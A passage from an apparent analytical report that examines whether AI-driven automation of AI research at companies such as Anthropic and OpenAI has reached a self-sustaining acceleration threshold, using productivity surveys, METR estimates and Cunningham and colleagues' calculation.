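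AI is doing much more of the work. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. Anthropic also has an index of how much of its research and development is done by AI with only high-level human supervision. The index rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

The index measures who does the work, not how much faster it gets done. In Moravec's mixed model, a share of 26% would make progress only about 1.35 times as fast, because people would still contribute as much as before. The tasks that AI completes may also be the easier ones, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Similarly, each Anthropic engineer merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that code need not contain eight times as many useful ideas.

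Anthropic has not reported a sustained doubling in its pace of progress. METR estimates that the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a margin of error that includes a doubling. But Anthropic and its rivals were also adding staff and computing power during this period. A faster pace is evidence of self-sustaining acceleration only to the extent that these inputs cannot explain it.

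Cunningham and colleagues made the most direct attempt to test the condition. They asked how much each improvement in AI must help researchers for the loop to sustain itself, and used the Epoch Capabilities Index to measure improvement. Their calculation has three parts:

1. Algorithms and research effort have both grown about threefold a year, which makes the return on research equal to 1.
2. The index rises by about 6.5 points when computing power grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7. They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more computing power.
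3. One more point on the index must therefore raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. Those points must roughly double the amount of effective research for the next doubling of efficiency to arrive as quickly.

To calculate the actual figure, they started with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. That is a gain of 9% per point over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, well below the 15% threshold. To reach the threshold, AI would have had to make the staff roughly ten times as productive.

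Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. In METR's survey, technical workers estimated their own gains at 1.4 to 2 times, and a doubling over the same 16 points would be a gain of only about 4% per point. Even an accurate figure for engineers would overstate the effect on research, since experiments also need computing power.

But the 9% is an average, and the benefit from each point seems to be rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, so it evidently found the latest models much more useful than earlier ones. If one of the two doublings in the fourfold gain came from the last four points, each of those points would be worth 19%, which is above the threshold.

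The threshold is also uncertain. Estimates of how fast algorithms improve range from threefold to tenfold a year. Using the tenfold estimate and leaving the other figures unchanged would lower the threshold from 15% to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. The calculation is therefore some evidence that the loop was not self-sustaining on average over this period, but it does not rule out that the loop has recently become so. Chan and colleagues likewise say that automation has not reached the threshold and is probably approaching it. They cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so the two papers should not count as independent evidence.

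Evidence from research is similarly mixed. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview chose a better next step in a project than people at Anthropic did 64% of the time, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025. But GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Progress also appears slower in METR's results on tasks that need judgement and in Naam's data on real work at OpenAI than it does on the best-known measures.

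A feedback loop could also start and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to improve some parts of a system more than others, causing what they call growth spurts. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI makes one of them a thousand times as efficient. The total cost falls by only about half, and improving the same process further would save almost nothing. Progress during the spurt might meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration, but a forecaster who assumed it would continue would be wrong.

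Some abilities might also accelerate without others. AI could become very good at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as making code run faster, and these abilities are the most important to the research loop. It might improve more slowly at work that depends on scarce data or human judgement. Cunningham and colleagues consider narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than broad acceleration. It would show up first in the efficiency of algorithms and in coding and mathematics tests, and perhaps hardly at all in economic output.

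Companies could answer much of this with data they already have. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide spending among staff, experiments and AI labour, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. The best single experiment would be to give research teams different amounts of labour and computing power at random and compare their progress. That would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying the amount of AI labour instead of the number of people.
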